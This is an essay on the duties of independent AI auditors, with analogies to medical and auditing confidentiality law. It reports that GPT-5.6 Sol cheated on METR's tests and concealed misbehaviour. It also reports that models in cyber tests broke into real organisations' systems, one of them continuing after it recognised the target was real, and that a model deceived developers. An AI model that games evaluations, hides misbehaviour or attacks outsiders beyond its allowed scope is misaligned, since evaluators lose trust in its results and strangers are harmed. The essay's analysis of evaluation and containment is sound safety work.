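An auditor first has to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model's score depends on its instructions, the software through which it uses tools, and how long it may work. If an auditor sets these up badly, a capable model looks weak, which favours the developer in a test of dangerous abilities. The developer usually knows the best setup, so an auditor should accept its advice. The auditor should also try other setups, because the developer has little reason to point out the one in which its model is most dangerous.

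The auditor also has to notice when a model isn't taking the test as intended. A model may behave better than usual if it recognises a test, or score higher than its abilities justify if it cheats, so an auditor who looks only at the scores can be wrong in either direction.

Finally, the auditor has to know what a result doesn't show. If a model fails to break into ten practice networks, that is some evidence that it would fail on similar networks, but very little evidence about what it could do with better tools or a month to work.

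Suppose an auditor gets each of these three things right 80% of the time, and catches a defect only when it gets all three right. It then catches about 51% of serious defects. If one in five systems has a serious defect, a clean report lowers the risk that a system has one from 20% to 10.9%. That is still too high for a hospital that requires less than 10%, even if the auditor is completely honest.

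The minimum duty is to assess a claim only with enough skill to have a good chance of discovering if it is false. Otherwise, a clean report might mean only that the auditors didn't know where to look.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026) had expanded its test set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Estimates for the strongest models therefore depend on few tasks.

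GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
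| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first of the three estimates would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The last is nearly seven working weeks. METR said none of the three was a robust measurement.

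A simplified example shows how much the scoring of cheating can matter. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards the four attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so depending on the scoring, these tasks could be longer than the model's time horizon, shorter than it, or equal to it.

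Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes may overstate its ability, because real work often doesn't offer the same shortcut. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

The confidence interval reflects uncertainty within one method, not uncertainty about which method to use. For METR's standard method, the top of the interval is 8 times the bottom, but changing the scoring multiplies the estimate by about 24, from 11.3 hours to about 270. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5 to 40" would have thought 270 hours very unlikely.

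An auditor has a duty to say when a reasonable change of method would change its conclusion. It should name the choice of method, give the result under each reasonable alternative, and say whether the conclusion still holds. This is a minimum duty because, if no auditor met it, readers couldn't tell whether a result depended on an arbitrary choice, and a lenient auditor could try several methods and publish the most flattering result. Choosing the main method before seeing the results also helps, but it matters less if the auditor reports the alternatives.

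METR was candid about limits but still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers could see that the judgment relied partly on the developer's own numbers and trust it a little less for that reason.

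METR was also careful about what it concluded from the model's bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. But it warned that it might become more worried if future models visibly misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. METR said that ordinary testing before release can't distinguish these two explanations without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

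METR warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not led it to change any conclusions.

### When a test reaches strangers

An audit can also harm people who don't know about it. In several tests during 2026, AI models attacked real organisations. The best-known case, the break-in at Hugging Face, began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, but other cases involved outside testers.

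Three developers had trouble with tests by Irregular, an Israeli start-up. Irregular builds simulated computer networks and tells models to attack them, so that developers can learn how dangerous their models would be in a hacker's hands. It has about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

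OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that in one scenario, the fictional target company shared its name with a real web domain, which Irregular's background check had missed. Some of the models attacked the real site.

The instructions described the network incorrectly and did nothing to contain the models. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting what agents can do and testing the emergency shutdown.

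A model's own judgement is not a reliable safeguard either. Anthropic reports that one of its models recognised that its target was real and carried on, while its newest model stopped. Newer models may be more likely to stop, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents.

Incidents like these are also easy to miss. Anthropic found the six runs only after reviewing 141,006. Someone who read 300 of those at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular adds that the problems usually appeared late, often hundreds of steps into a run, and that monitoring software is hard to use for catching them because nearly everything a model does in these tests looks like an attack. Testers therefore need to check the network connections before a test starts rather than rely on the logs to find problems.

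#### Realism and containment

Irregular argues, correctly, that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A sealed test may make a model look less dangerous than it is, but the auditor can tell readers that the test was less realistic. If a model with internet access attacks outside systems, the people whose systems it attacks never agreed to take part and may not find out.

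UK AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, and in a few runs they used it against real people. The Record reports that the model was Anthropic's Mythos 5 and that it deceived software developers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of the work.

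Deadlines make mistakes more likely. Irregular says that developers typically expect results in 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check an environment with many parts. An auditor that can't check containment by the deadline should ask for more time or refuse the test.

#### Who was responsible

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that OpenAI attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic took more of the blame, saying that both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand and watched the logs more closely, and that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

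The organisation that runs the test environment should be mainly responsible for containment, because it can best check it. The developer should check too, since it often supplies a model without the usual safeguards. But the contract should name one organisation to confirm containment before each test. Otherwise, both may assume that the other has done it.

#### Who told the victims

Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. At first it could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Three days is fairly quick, but the earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed because nobody was looking for them. Irregular says it made sure the affected parties heard about the incidents, but does not say who told them or when. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, according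 to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

Irregular delayed its public account until its customers had made their own statements. That delay is defensible for a public account, but an auditor should warn victims as soon as it knows, without needing the developer's permission. The warning need only explain what happened, when, and which systems or data the model reached, so it can leave out the developer's secrets.

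An auditor that finds a fault in its test setup should also tell its other clients. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a client should be able to find out later whether its own tests used a faulty setup. This requires the auditor to record which configuration each test used.

Irregular's public account left important questions open. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company didn't give the total number of incidents. Irregular traced the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic described three incidents, each in a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the incidents that customers disclosed after Anthropic's, but its account doesn't make this clear.

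#### Is this a minimal duty?

The participation condition requires auditors to take care not to harm outsiders, at least in dangerous tests, because developers and governments would probably stop allowing tests if no auditor contained them. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and UK AISI stopped its riskiest ones. The credibility condition doesn't require this care, since a report can be informative even if the test behind it harmed a stranger.

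Auditors have a duty to take care not to harm third parties. Breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong for the same reasons whether or not it is part of an audit, and the developer can't consent on the stranger's behalf. So an auditor must contain its tests, be able to stop them, and warn anyone the tests harm.

### Keeping the developer's secrets safe

An auditor can also harm a developer by failing to protect the developer's secrets. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It checks the background and references of new staff and trains them individually, including with mock questions designed to draw out secrets. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the people evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename. The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as staff confirming that they don't have access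 to one company's model, which may let listeners work out whose model they do have.

METR still had a security incident the following month. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers had put an experimental application on a personal server, where a fault left it open to the internet. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of computing credits. METR didn't notice, partly because heavy use was normal and partly because the developer had given it the credits for free, so there was no bill to raise the alarm. (This is another reason for auditors to pay for their ordinary use of models.)

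In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. An outside researcher found a bug that could have exposed some sensitive model data, which METR had put in the wrong database. METR believes nobody exploited the bug. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

METR's February policy didn't prevent either problem, but it probably limited the damage in March, because the researcher whose key the attackers stole had no access to sensitive material. METR also deserves credit for publishing the details, which other auditors can learn from.

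#### How risk grows with access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the security risks of different kinds of access. The researchers wrote it for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops and interviews involving 39 experts in all. The table gives some of their ratings and suggested precautions.

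| What the auditor can do | Risks rated high | Suggested precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query the model | Someone gets round its safeguards | Time-limited access; agreed rules for disclosing weaknesses |
| Read its internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Secure computing environments that don't allow copying |
| Change its internals | Tampering; removal of safeguards; harmful use; access that continues after the audit | Isolated environments; access that expires automatically |
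| See training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure | Access only to what the task requires |
| See the developer's test results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling; tools that detect data leaving the system |

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall. They stress that no type is free of risk, and that stolen passwords and forgotten accounts make every type more dangerous. They also suggest screening an auditor's staff, requiring the auditor to destroy data, and assessing its security before it gets access.

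These ratings are judgements about how much each type of access would help an attacker, and Hurel and colleagues call them only indicative. They don't measure how often auditors leak, and many of the report's real-world examples don't involve auditors. The report, which Google supported, also focuses on risks that people cause and mostly leaves aside misbehaviour by models. An auditor who followed its advice on passwords and storage could still have had an incident like Irregular's.

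The ratings do give auditors a security reason to ask only for the access that a claim requires, since an auditor can't lose model weights it never receives. An auditor that needs the weights can work on the developer's premises and computers. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025) described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not yet feasible. The embedded evaluations of autumn 2026 suggest that it has become feasible, at least for a few auditors.

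Auditors in a voluntary system have a minimum duty to maintain security that matches the sensitivity of the material, because developers would otherwise refuse them access. The minimum does not include particular measures, since a team that works only on the developer's computers needs fewer of its own. The developer should state its security requirements before the engagement starts and apply them to every auditor with the same access. Otherwise it can invent a security objection whenever an auditor asks for something that would embarrass it.

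### Would too few auditors qualify?

Skill, containment and security all cost money, and the field has only a handful of established groups. Very high entry standards might leave nobody to re-check an audit or replace an auditor with a conflict of interest.

Tlaie and Farrell discuss a related objection, that governments shouldn't require outside assessments until the necessary infrastructure exists. They reply that governments can begin with the most capable models and most serious uses, and that waiting could entrench bad practices.

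To be competent, an auditor needs only the skills required by the claim it is auditing. Suppose there are 40 groups and four important skills, and each group has a 30% chance of having each skill, independently of the others. On average, 12 groups could audit a claim that requires one skill, but probably no group would have all four. A standard that required all four skills of every auditor would therefore exclude groups that could competently audit narrower claims.

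Dividing an audit among specialists works less well for broad claims, such as the claim that a company manages its risks well. Several specialists can each do good work and still miss a problem that falls between their fields. Somebody has to combine their findings, and that person must know enough about each field to see what the specialists left out.

Containment standards should depend on how dangerous the test is. They can't be relaxed for small groups, because a victim is no better off if the auditor was small. A group that checks whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice needs little containment, but one that tells a model to attack computers needs a great deal. General entry standards might not have prevented the incidents at Irregular, which would probably have met most of them because it had experience with several leading developers and had raised about $80 million. Checking the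 network before each test would have been more useful.

New groups also need a way to prove their skill without years of published audits. A government institute or a developer could give them models with planted defects and count how many they find. A group that found eight out of ten would have shown real ability, but with so few defects its true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%. Planted defects might also be easier to find than natural ones, but the test would still give readers a rough estimate of d, which they don't have for most auditors today. A small group could take the test as easily as a large one. Professional bodies and the law would have to settle whether it should lead to formal accreditation.

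## How an auditor's duties differ from a doctor's

An auditor should not keep its conclusion secret as a doctor does, because a doctor examines patients for their own benefit, while an auditor examines an AI developer mainly for the benefit of other people. Patients tell doctors things that could embarrass them or lose them a job, because they expect the doctor to keep quiet. A developer might ask an auditor for the same promise, arguing that staff admit mistakes only when they feel safe, and that a company whose auditor publishes an unflattering conclusion will tell the next one as little as it can. These are fair reasons to keep some of the evidence secret, but not the conclusion.

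### Clinical trust

Clinical trust is a patient's willingness to disclose private facts and submit to treatment because the doctor has a duty to act for the patient. A man who tells his doctor how much he drinks takes a risk, since his employer or insurer could use the information against him. He takes that risk because the doctor can treat him better if she knows, and she is allowed to use what he says only to help him.

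In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook since 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress start from four principles: respect people's choices, do good, avoid harm and be fair. They give three reasons for medical confidentiality: patients would otherwise withhold facts the doctor needs, people have a right to control private information about themselves, and doctors have promised confidentiality, at least implicitly.

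Only some of the reasons for medical confidentiality apply to auditing a company. Developers, like patients, would hold back information if they expected it to leak, so the participation condition applies here too. But a company has no body or intimate life to expose, so its claim to privacy is weaker than a patient's, although it has trade secrets and its employees have private lives. An auditor who has told the public to expect a conclusion also can't promise the developer to keep that conclusion secret.

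The bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes thinks that medicine has its own ethics, which nobody could derive from everyday morality. Rhodes (2020) points out in *Medical Ethics* that most people may pass on what they hear about others, but a doctor may not. In *Hobbesian Medical Ethics*, she derives doctors' duties from a commitment to seek and preserve trust, a method she borrows from Thomas Hobbes, who derived rulers' duties from their commitment to seek and preserve peace. Her book *The Trusted Doctor* lists 16 duties, the first of which is "to seek trust and be deserving of it".

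Her method resembles the removal test, because both derive duties from what a practice can't do without. But an auditor needs the developer to trust it with secrets and readers to trust it to tell them what it found. These two parties want different things, so a very discreet auditor may please the developer but worry readers. Doctors have this problem less often, because the patient is usually both the source of the information and the person it helps.

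Onora O'Neill, a philosopher who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argued that people should trust those who deserve it and distrust the rest. The aim should therefore be trustworthiness that outsiders can recognise, rather than more trust. A charming doctor can have devoted patients and poor results. If an auditor hides most of its findings, a hospital that fully trusts it would be safer trusting it less.

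O'Neill was also wary of auditing. She thought that crude performance indicators pushed professionals to meet targets rather than serve the people who depended on them. She preferred "intelligent accountability", in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the work and explain their judgement. An AI audit that ends in a reasoned report is closer to this than one that ends in a score. Readers still need a way to judge the auditor, and they have less evidence than patients have about a doctor. A patient often finds out whether a treatment worked, but someone who reads that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer may never find out whether that was right.

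### The two relationships compared

| | Doctor and patient | Auditor and developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should benefit | The patient | Relying parties |
| Who is vulnerable | The patient | Relying parties, and to a lesser extent the developer |
| Who knows more | The doctor, about medicine | The developer, about its own system |
| Who pays | The patient, an insurer, an employer or the state | The developer, donors or the state |
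| Proper attitude | Belief, unless there is a reason for doubt | Doubt, until there is evidence |
| What consent covers | Treatment, and sharing of information | Entry and access, but not the findings |
| Whom confidentiality protects | The patient | The developer's secrets, and the public from dangerous details |

A patient depends on the doctor and is often in pain or afraid. A leak can badly hurt a developer, but the developer can also refuse the auditor access or hire a different one next time. The people with the most to lose from a missed defect usually have no part in the audit.

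The difference in attitude comes from the incentives of the person giving the information. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have chest pain, 180 of them report it, and 8 of the other 800 report it falsely. A patient who reports chest pain then has it about 96% of the time, so a doctor who believes these reports will seldom be wrong. Now suppose that 200 of 1,000 developers have a system with a serious defect, and that all 1,000 say their system is sound. The auditor learns nothing from a developer's statement, because the chance of a defect is still 20%. Doctors also become more sceptical when a patient has a reason to lie, for instance to get an addictive drug.

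Patients can withdraw consent in the middle of treatment, even if this damages their health, and the doctor has to stop. In a voluntary audit, the developer can also end the auditor's access. But part of the harm falls on relying parties, who never agreed to it, so the developer shouldn't have a right to hide that it ended the audit.

### Why the law protects a therapist's notes

Two US Supreme Court decisions show how much confidentiality depends on the purpose of a relationship. In both cases, one side wanted records that a professional had made in confidence, and the justices considered what the professional's work required.

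The earlier events behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) took place on 27 June 1991, when Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen while answering a call about a fight. She said that he was about to stab another man. His relatives said that he was unarmed. Redmond then had about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a clinical social worker. The administrator of Allen's estate sued and asked for Beyer's notes, which Beyer and Redmond refused to disclose even after the judge ordered it. The judge told the jury that it could presume the notes would have hurt Redmond's side, and the jury awarded the estate $545,000. An appeals court overturned the verdict, and seven of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the law protected the notes. They reasoned in these steps:

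1. Everyone normally owes the courts their evidence, so an exception must serve a public good important enough to outweigh the search for truth.
2. A doctor can often treat a physical illness by relying on an examination and tests. A psychotherapist needs the patient to talk frankly about memories and fears, and the mere possibility of disclosure may prevent that.
3. The public benefits from effective therapy as well as the patient. For example, a community may suffer if its police officers can't get help after a traumatic event.
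4. The courts lose little evidence, because patients who expected disclosure would not have made the damaging statements in the first place.
5. All 50 states and the District of Columbia already protected psychotherapy in some form.
6. Patients must be able to predict whether the protection will apply. The appeals court had wanted judges to weigh privacy against the need for evidence in each case, but the justices thought that this would make the promise nearly worthless.

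The justices said in a footnote that the protection must give way if only the therapist's disclosure can avert a serious threat of harm. The protection also may not cover everything a psychiatrist does. Psychiatric News' *Too Early to Judge Impact Of Precedent-Setting Ruling* quotes law professor Melissa Nelson's view that talk therapy needs confidentiality but medication works without it.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, writing that the rule would cause "occasional injustice" because it would sometimes stop people from proving a valid claim. He doubted that many patients think about lawsuits, and asked how psychotherapy had thrived before the law protected it. He noted that people also get help by confiding in their mothers, but no law keeps a mother from testifying. He thought that if Redmond wanted the benefits of telling the truth in therapy, it was fair for her to accept the consequences.

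His factual objection is a good one, because the majority cited studies only in a footnote and mostly reasoned from what seemed plausible. Developers also tend to assert that they need secrecy without showing that they do, so it is fair to ask whether they would really refuse an audit or would just prefer better terms.

Scalia also noted that fourteen outside briefs, mostly from organisations of therapists and social workers, supported Redmond's side and none supported the estate. He attributed this to the lack of any self-interested organisation devoted to the pursuit of truth in the federal courts. Relying parties are similarly unrepresented when a developer and an auditor negotiate the terms of an audit.

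Confidentiality should be predictable in auditing too, so a developer and an auditor should agree before the audit starts on what may stay secret. If they decide afterwards, the developer can choose what to keep secret based on how embarrassing each finding is, and the auditor can't tell the staff it interviews what will happen to their answers.

### Why it doesn't protect an auditor's papers

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984) concerned an accounting firm that audited the oil company Amerada Hess. As part of the audit, the firm estimated how much extra tax the company might owe if the Internal Revenue Service challenged its returns. The firm's papers recorded interviews with staff, opinions on doubtful tax positions and a worst-case analysis. They amounted to a guide to the "soft spots" in the company's tax return.

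In 1975, the IRS began a routine check of Amerada's taxes for 1972 to 1974. It found questionable payments of $7,830 from a "special disbursement account", opened a criminal investigation and demanded papers from Amerada's auditor, Arthur Young. Amerada told the firm not to comply. An appeals court sided with Amerada on these papers. It feared that companies would be less open with their auditors if the IRS could read the auditors' papers, and that investors would then get less reliable accounts. Nearly the same argument later succeeded in *Jaffee*.

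The justices unanimously rejected it. They agreed that the papers were relevant to the investigation and pointed out that Congress had given the IRS broad powers to collect information. They refused to create an exception that Congress hadn't made, particularly since federal law recognised no general confidentiality between accountants and clients.

The justices then considered whether an auditor resembles a lawyer, whose working papers do have some protection. A lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and must present the client's case in the best possible light. An independent auditor, by contrast, "assumes a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". They called this the "public watchdog" function and said the auditor owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public.

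The remaining fear was that companies would stop talking to their auditors. The justices answered that an auditor has to check what management says. If management withholds too much, the auditor can't give a clean opinion. It has to qualify its opinion, give an adverse one, or say that it couldn't reach one, any of which would warn investors. The justices thought responsible managers wouldn't risk that just to hide a doubtful tax position.

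They also thought that secrecy could damage the audit. If investors saw the auditor as the company's advocate, they might stop believing the auditor's reports, even accurate ones. An audit's value to investors therefore depends on the auditor being independent in appearance as well as in fact.

The ruling covered the auditor's opinions as well as facts about the company. In *Textron Inc. v. United States*, a brief in a later dispute over tax papers, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that an auditor's papers contain the auditor's judgement on whether the client's tax position is correct.

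#### What carries over to AI

*Arthur Young* is weaker support for AI auditors than the watchdog passage suggests. The justices were interpreting a tax law, and they decided only that the IRS could see the papers, not that the public could. They left the choice between the competing interests to Congress and accepted that the public has an interest in companies being open with their auditors. By then, the IRS's own guidelines also allowed such requests only in unusual circumstances.

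The justices' answer to the fear that companies would withhold information from their auditors also depended on Amerada's legal duty to publish audited accounts. Because of that duty, Amerada couldn't escape a bad opinion by going without an auditor. An AI developer can cancel a voluntary audit, and few investors or customers yet expect a clean report from every developer. The threat of a qualified opinion is therefore weaker, and AI auditors have to offer developers more secrecy for their evidence than the justices gave Amerada.

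The reasoning about whom an auditor serves doesn't depend on tax law, though. Who pays doesn't settle whom a therapist or an auditor serves. Redmond and her therapist worked for the same village, so her employer was paying for her counselling, but the counselling was for Redmond. Amerada was Arthur Young's client, but the audit was for investors.

### The argument, premise by premise

The two cases suggest an argument about what an audited company may keep secret:

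1. Someone who wants to keep others from learning something that matters to them needs a justification. For a professional's confidentiality, the usual justification is that the work would fail without it.
2. Clinical work is for the person who discloses. The doctor can finish the work without telling anyone else what the examination found.
3. Audit work is for people other than the company that discloses. It isn't finished until they learn what the auditor concluded.
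4. Keeping some of the evidence secret helps an audit to take place, and readers can still learn from the conclusion.
5. Keeping the conclusion secret leaves those readers with nothing, so it defeats the purpose of the audit.
6. An audited company may therefore claim secrecy for some of the evidence, but not for the conclusion.

One could object that confidentiality has justifications besides the work it makes possible. A surgeon who gossips about a patient after a successful operation does wrong, even if the patient never hears of it and no one's treatment suffers, because the patient has a right to privacy and the surgeon has broken a promise. Similarly, a developer owns its training methods and could object to a leak even if every future audit went ahead.

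This is right, so the premise states only the usual justification. But the other justifications don't help a developer suppress an auditor's conclusion. A developer that owns a training method doesn't own an auditor's opinion about the risks of the resulting model, any more than a restaurant owns a health inspector's opinion of its kitchen. An auditor could promise to keep its opinion confidential, but it would then have agreed not to do an audit for the public.

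A developer could also object that staff will say less if the conclusion is public, which would make the audit worse. That probably happens to some extent. If one system in five has a serious defect, and publication lowers the auditor's chance of detecting it from 80% to 50%, a clean report lowers a reader's estimate of the risk from 20% to 11.1%, instead of to 4.8%. That loss is considerable, but if the conclusion is kept private, the reader's estimate stays at 20%.

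The premise about evidence is the most open to abuse, because "some of the evidence" could be stretched to mean nearly all of it. METR's redacted November report on Anthropic was near the limit of what the premise allows. But the argument doesn't justify hiding the evidence from everyone. In *Arthur Young*, the justices let a government agency see papers that the public couldn't, which gives some support for letting a government institute read the full version of a redacted AI audit.

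### Doctors with duties to outsiders

The argument assumes that clinical work is for the patient, but doctors sometimes have to act for other people. The best-known case is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the lawsuit, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill an unnamed young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain Poddar, and had the therapy notes destroyed. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October 1969.

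Her parents sued, and the court allowed them to pursue a claim that the therapists should have protected her. The law generally didn't require people to control someone else's behaviour or warn those it might endanger, but it made an exception for special relationships, and the court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient qualified. If therapists conclude that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone, or should have concluded it by the standards of their profession, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. They may have to warn the victim, call the police or take some other step.

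The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only show ordinary professional skill, and that the therapists in this case had allegedly predicted the killing correctly. It considered some unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that others might save. It recognised that therapy needs confidentiality, but weighed this against the public's interest in safety from violence.

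Buckner and Firestone (2000) recall in *Where the Public Peril Begins* that many observers thought the decision was an aberration that other courts were unlikely to follow. Most American states have since required or allowed therapists to warn people in this way.

*Tarasoff* shows that a doctor's confidentiality has exceptions, since a therapist must sometimes break a patient's confidence to save a stranger. The therapist still works for the patient, however, and need only tell the person in danger enough to stay safe. An auditor works for outsiders from the beginning, so it has less excuse for silence about a grave and immediate danger, even when the evidence is something it could normally keep secret. Auditors can overpredict disaster as therapists overpredict violence, so it makes sense to warn someone who can act, such as a regulator or the organisation in danger, and to reveal no more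 than necessary. *Tarasoff* concerns therapists and doesn't settle what the law requires of AI auditors.

#### Infectious disease

The Supreme Court of California relied partly on decisions going back to 1919, in which courts had held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. Many countries also require doctors to report certain diseases to a health authority.

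When a doctor reports a case of an infectious disease to the health authorities, the same consultation provides treatment for the patient and a report meant to protect people who might catch the disease. Health authorities usually publish the number of cases and advice on avoiding infection, but not the patients' names. The public learns the conclusion without most of the evidence, much as it can in an AI audit.

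#### Fitness for work

Doctors have what ethicists call dual loyalty when they owe duties both to the person they are examining or treating and to someone else, such as an employer, a prison or an army. A doctor who examines a bus driver for the bus company is a common example. The company wants to know whether the driver can work safely, and so do the passengers.

In a well-run examination of this kind, the doctor tells the employer whether the driver is fit, unfit, or fit with restrictions, and normally keeps the diagnosis private. The company can then keep an unsafe driver off the road without learning, for example, that the driver has epilepsy. If the driver could veto a finding of "unfit", the examination would be useless to the company.

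A doctor examining a driver for a job is acting as an auditor in almost every respect. A driver who needs the job has a reason not to mention fainting, so the doctor should rely more on tests than on the driver's word.

The crash of a Germanwings airliner in March 2015 shows what can happen when important information stays with the doctors treating a patient. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, deliberately flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Doctors who were treating him had signed him off work, but they gave the notes to him, and he hid them from the airline. The doctors who certified pilots worked for the public, but they depended on Lubitz to tell them about his illness. Preventing such a case may require an exception to clinical confidentiality, as in *Tarasoff*, or a certifying examination that relies less on what the pilot says. The examination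 is the closer parallel for AI, since an auditor who learns only what the developer volunteers has the same weakness as those examiners.

Dual loyalty is most dangerous when the person under examination misunderstands it. A prisoner may confide in a prison doctor, believing the doctor is there only to treat him, and then find that the governor has heard about it. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Jaffee* that ethical therapists tell patients about the limits of confidentiality at the outset. Auditors owe a developer's staff the same explanation. Before an interview, they should tell employees who the report is for, whether it might quote them and whether their managers could work out who said what.

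### Oversight that keeps secrets from the public

Aviation and nuclear power raise the opposite difficulty, because both have respected systems of oversight that depend on secrecy.

Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator, the FAA, had started its own programme the year before, but decided that people would be more willing to report to an agency that couldn't punish them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports. The FAA can't normally use them to punish the people who sent them, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

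NASA's aviation safety reporting system keeps secret who made each report. NASA removes the identifying details before putting the reports in a public database, and it sends out warnings about hazards. The secrecy makes people willing to report, and the lessons still reach the crews and passengers they could help. An AI auditor could likewise publish what a developer's engineers said without revealing who said it.

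Nuclear peer review is harder to reconcile with the argument. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants, and rates it from 1 to 5. It doesn't publish its ratings or reports. Many people in the industry believe that plants have become safer partly because staff can be frank with INPO's inspectors.

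Private review can be better for safety than a public audit. Suppose 200 systems each have a serious defect. A confidential reviewer whom the staff trust finds 180 of the defects, and a public auditor who gets more guarded answers finds 100. If publicity forces developers to fix all 100, private review removes more defects as long as developers fix more than 100 of the 180, or about 56%. But outsiders can't tell whether developers fixed that many.

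INPO's members have unusually strong reasons to fix what its inspectors find. An accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company has an interest in its competitors' safety. Their chief executives learn how the plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The conclusions therefore reach the reviews' intended users, the other companies and the insurer. The public relies instead on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can read INPO's reports, publishes its own inspections and can shut a plant.

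The public regulator's power to intervene matters because private criticism can fail. Serious problems persisted at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania despite criticism from INPO, and in 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

AI developers could set up a similar system of peer review, and it might do a lot of good. They already have an industry body, and an accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But the United States has no AI regulator that can inspect any developer and halt its work, as the nuclear regulator can with power plants, so the public would have to take the companies' word for the results. Confidential peer review could supplement public audits but not replace them.

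### Where the line runs

The hard cases show that the argument should distinguish examinations by whom they serve, rather than by whether a doctor or an auditor performs them, because the people an examination serves need to learn its conclusion.

| Arrangement | Whom it serves | What they need to learn | What can stay private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychotherapy | The patient | Whatever helps the treatment | Nearly everything, from outsiders |
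| Fitness-for-work examination | The employer and the public | Whether the person can work safely | The diagnosis |
| Disease reporting | People who might catch the disease | Where it is spreading and how to avoid it | Patients' names |
| Confidential aviation reports | Crews and passengers | What went wrong | Who reported it |
| Nuclear peer review | Other operators and their insurer | The findings and ratings | All of it, from the public |
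| Public audit of an AI developer | Relying parties | The conclusion and its limits | Trade secrets, dangerous details and some other evidence |

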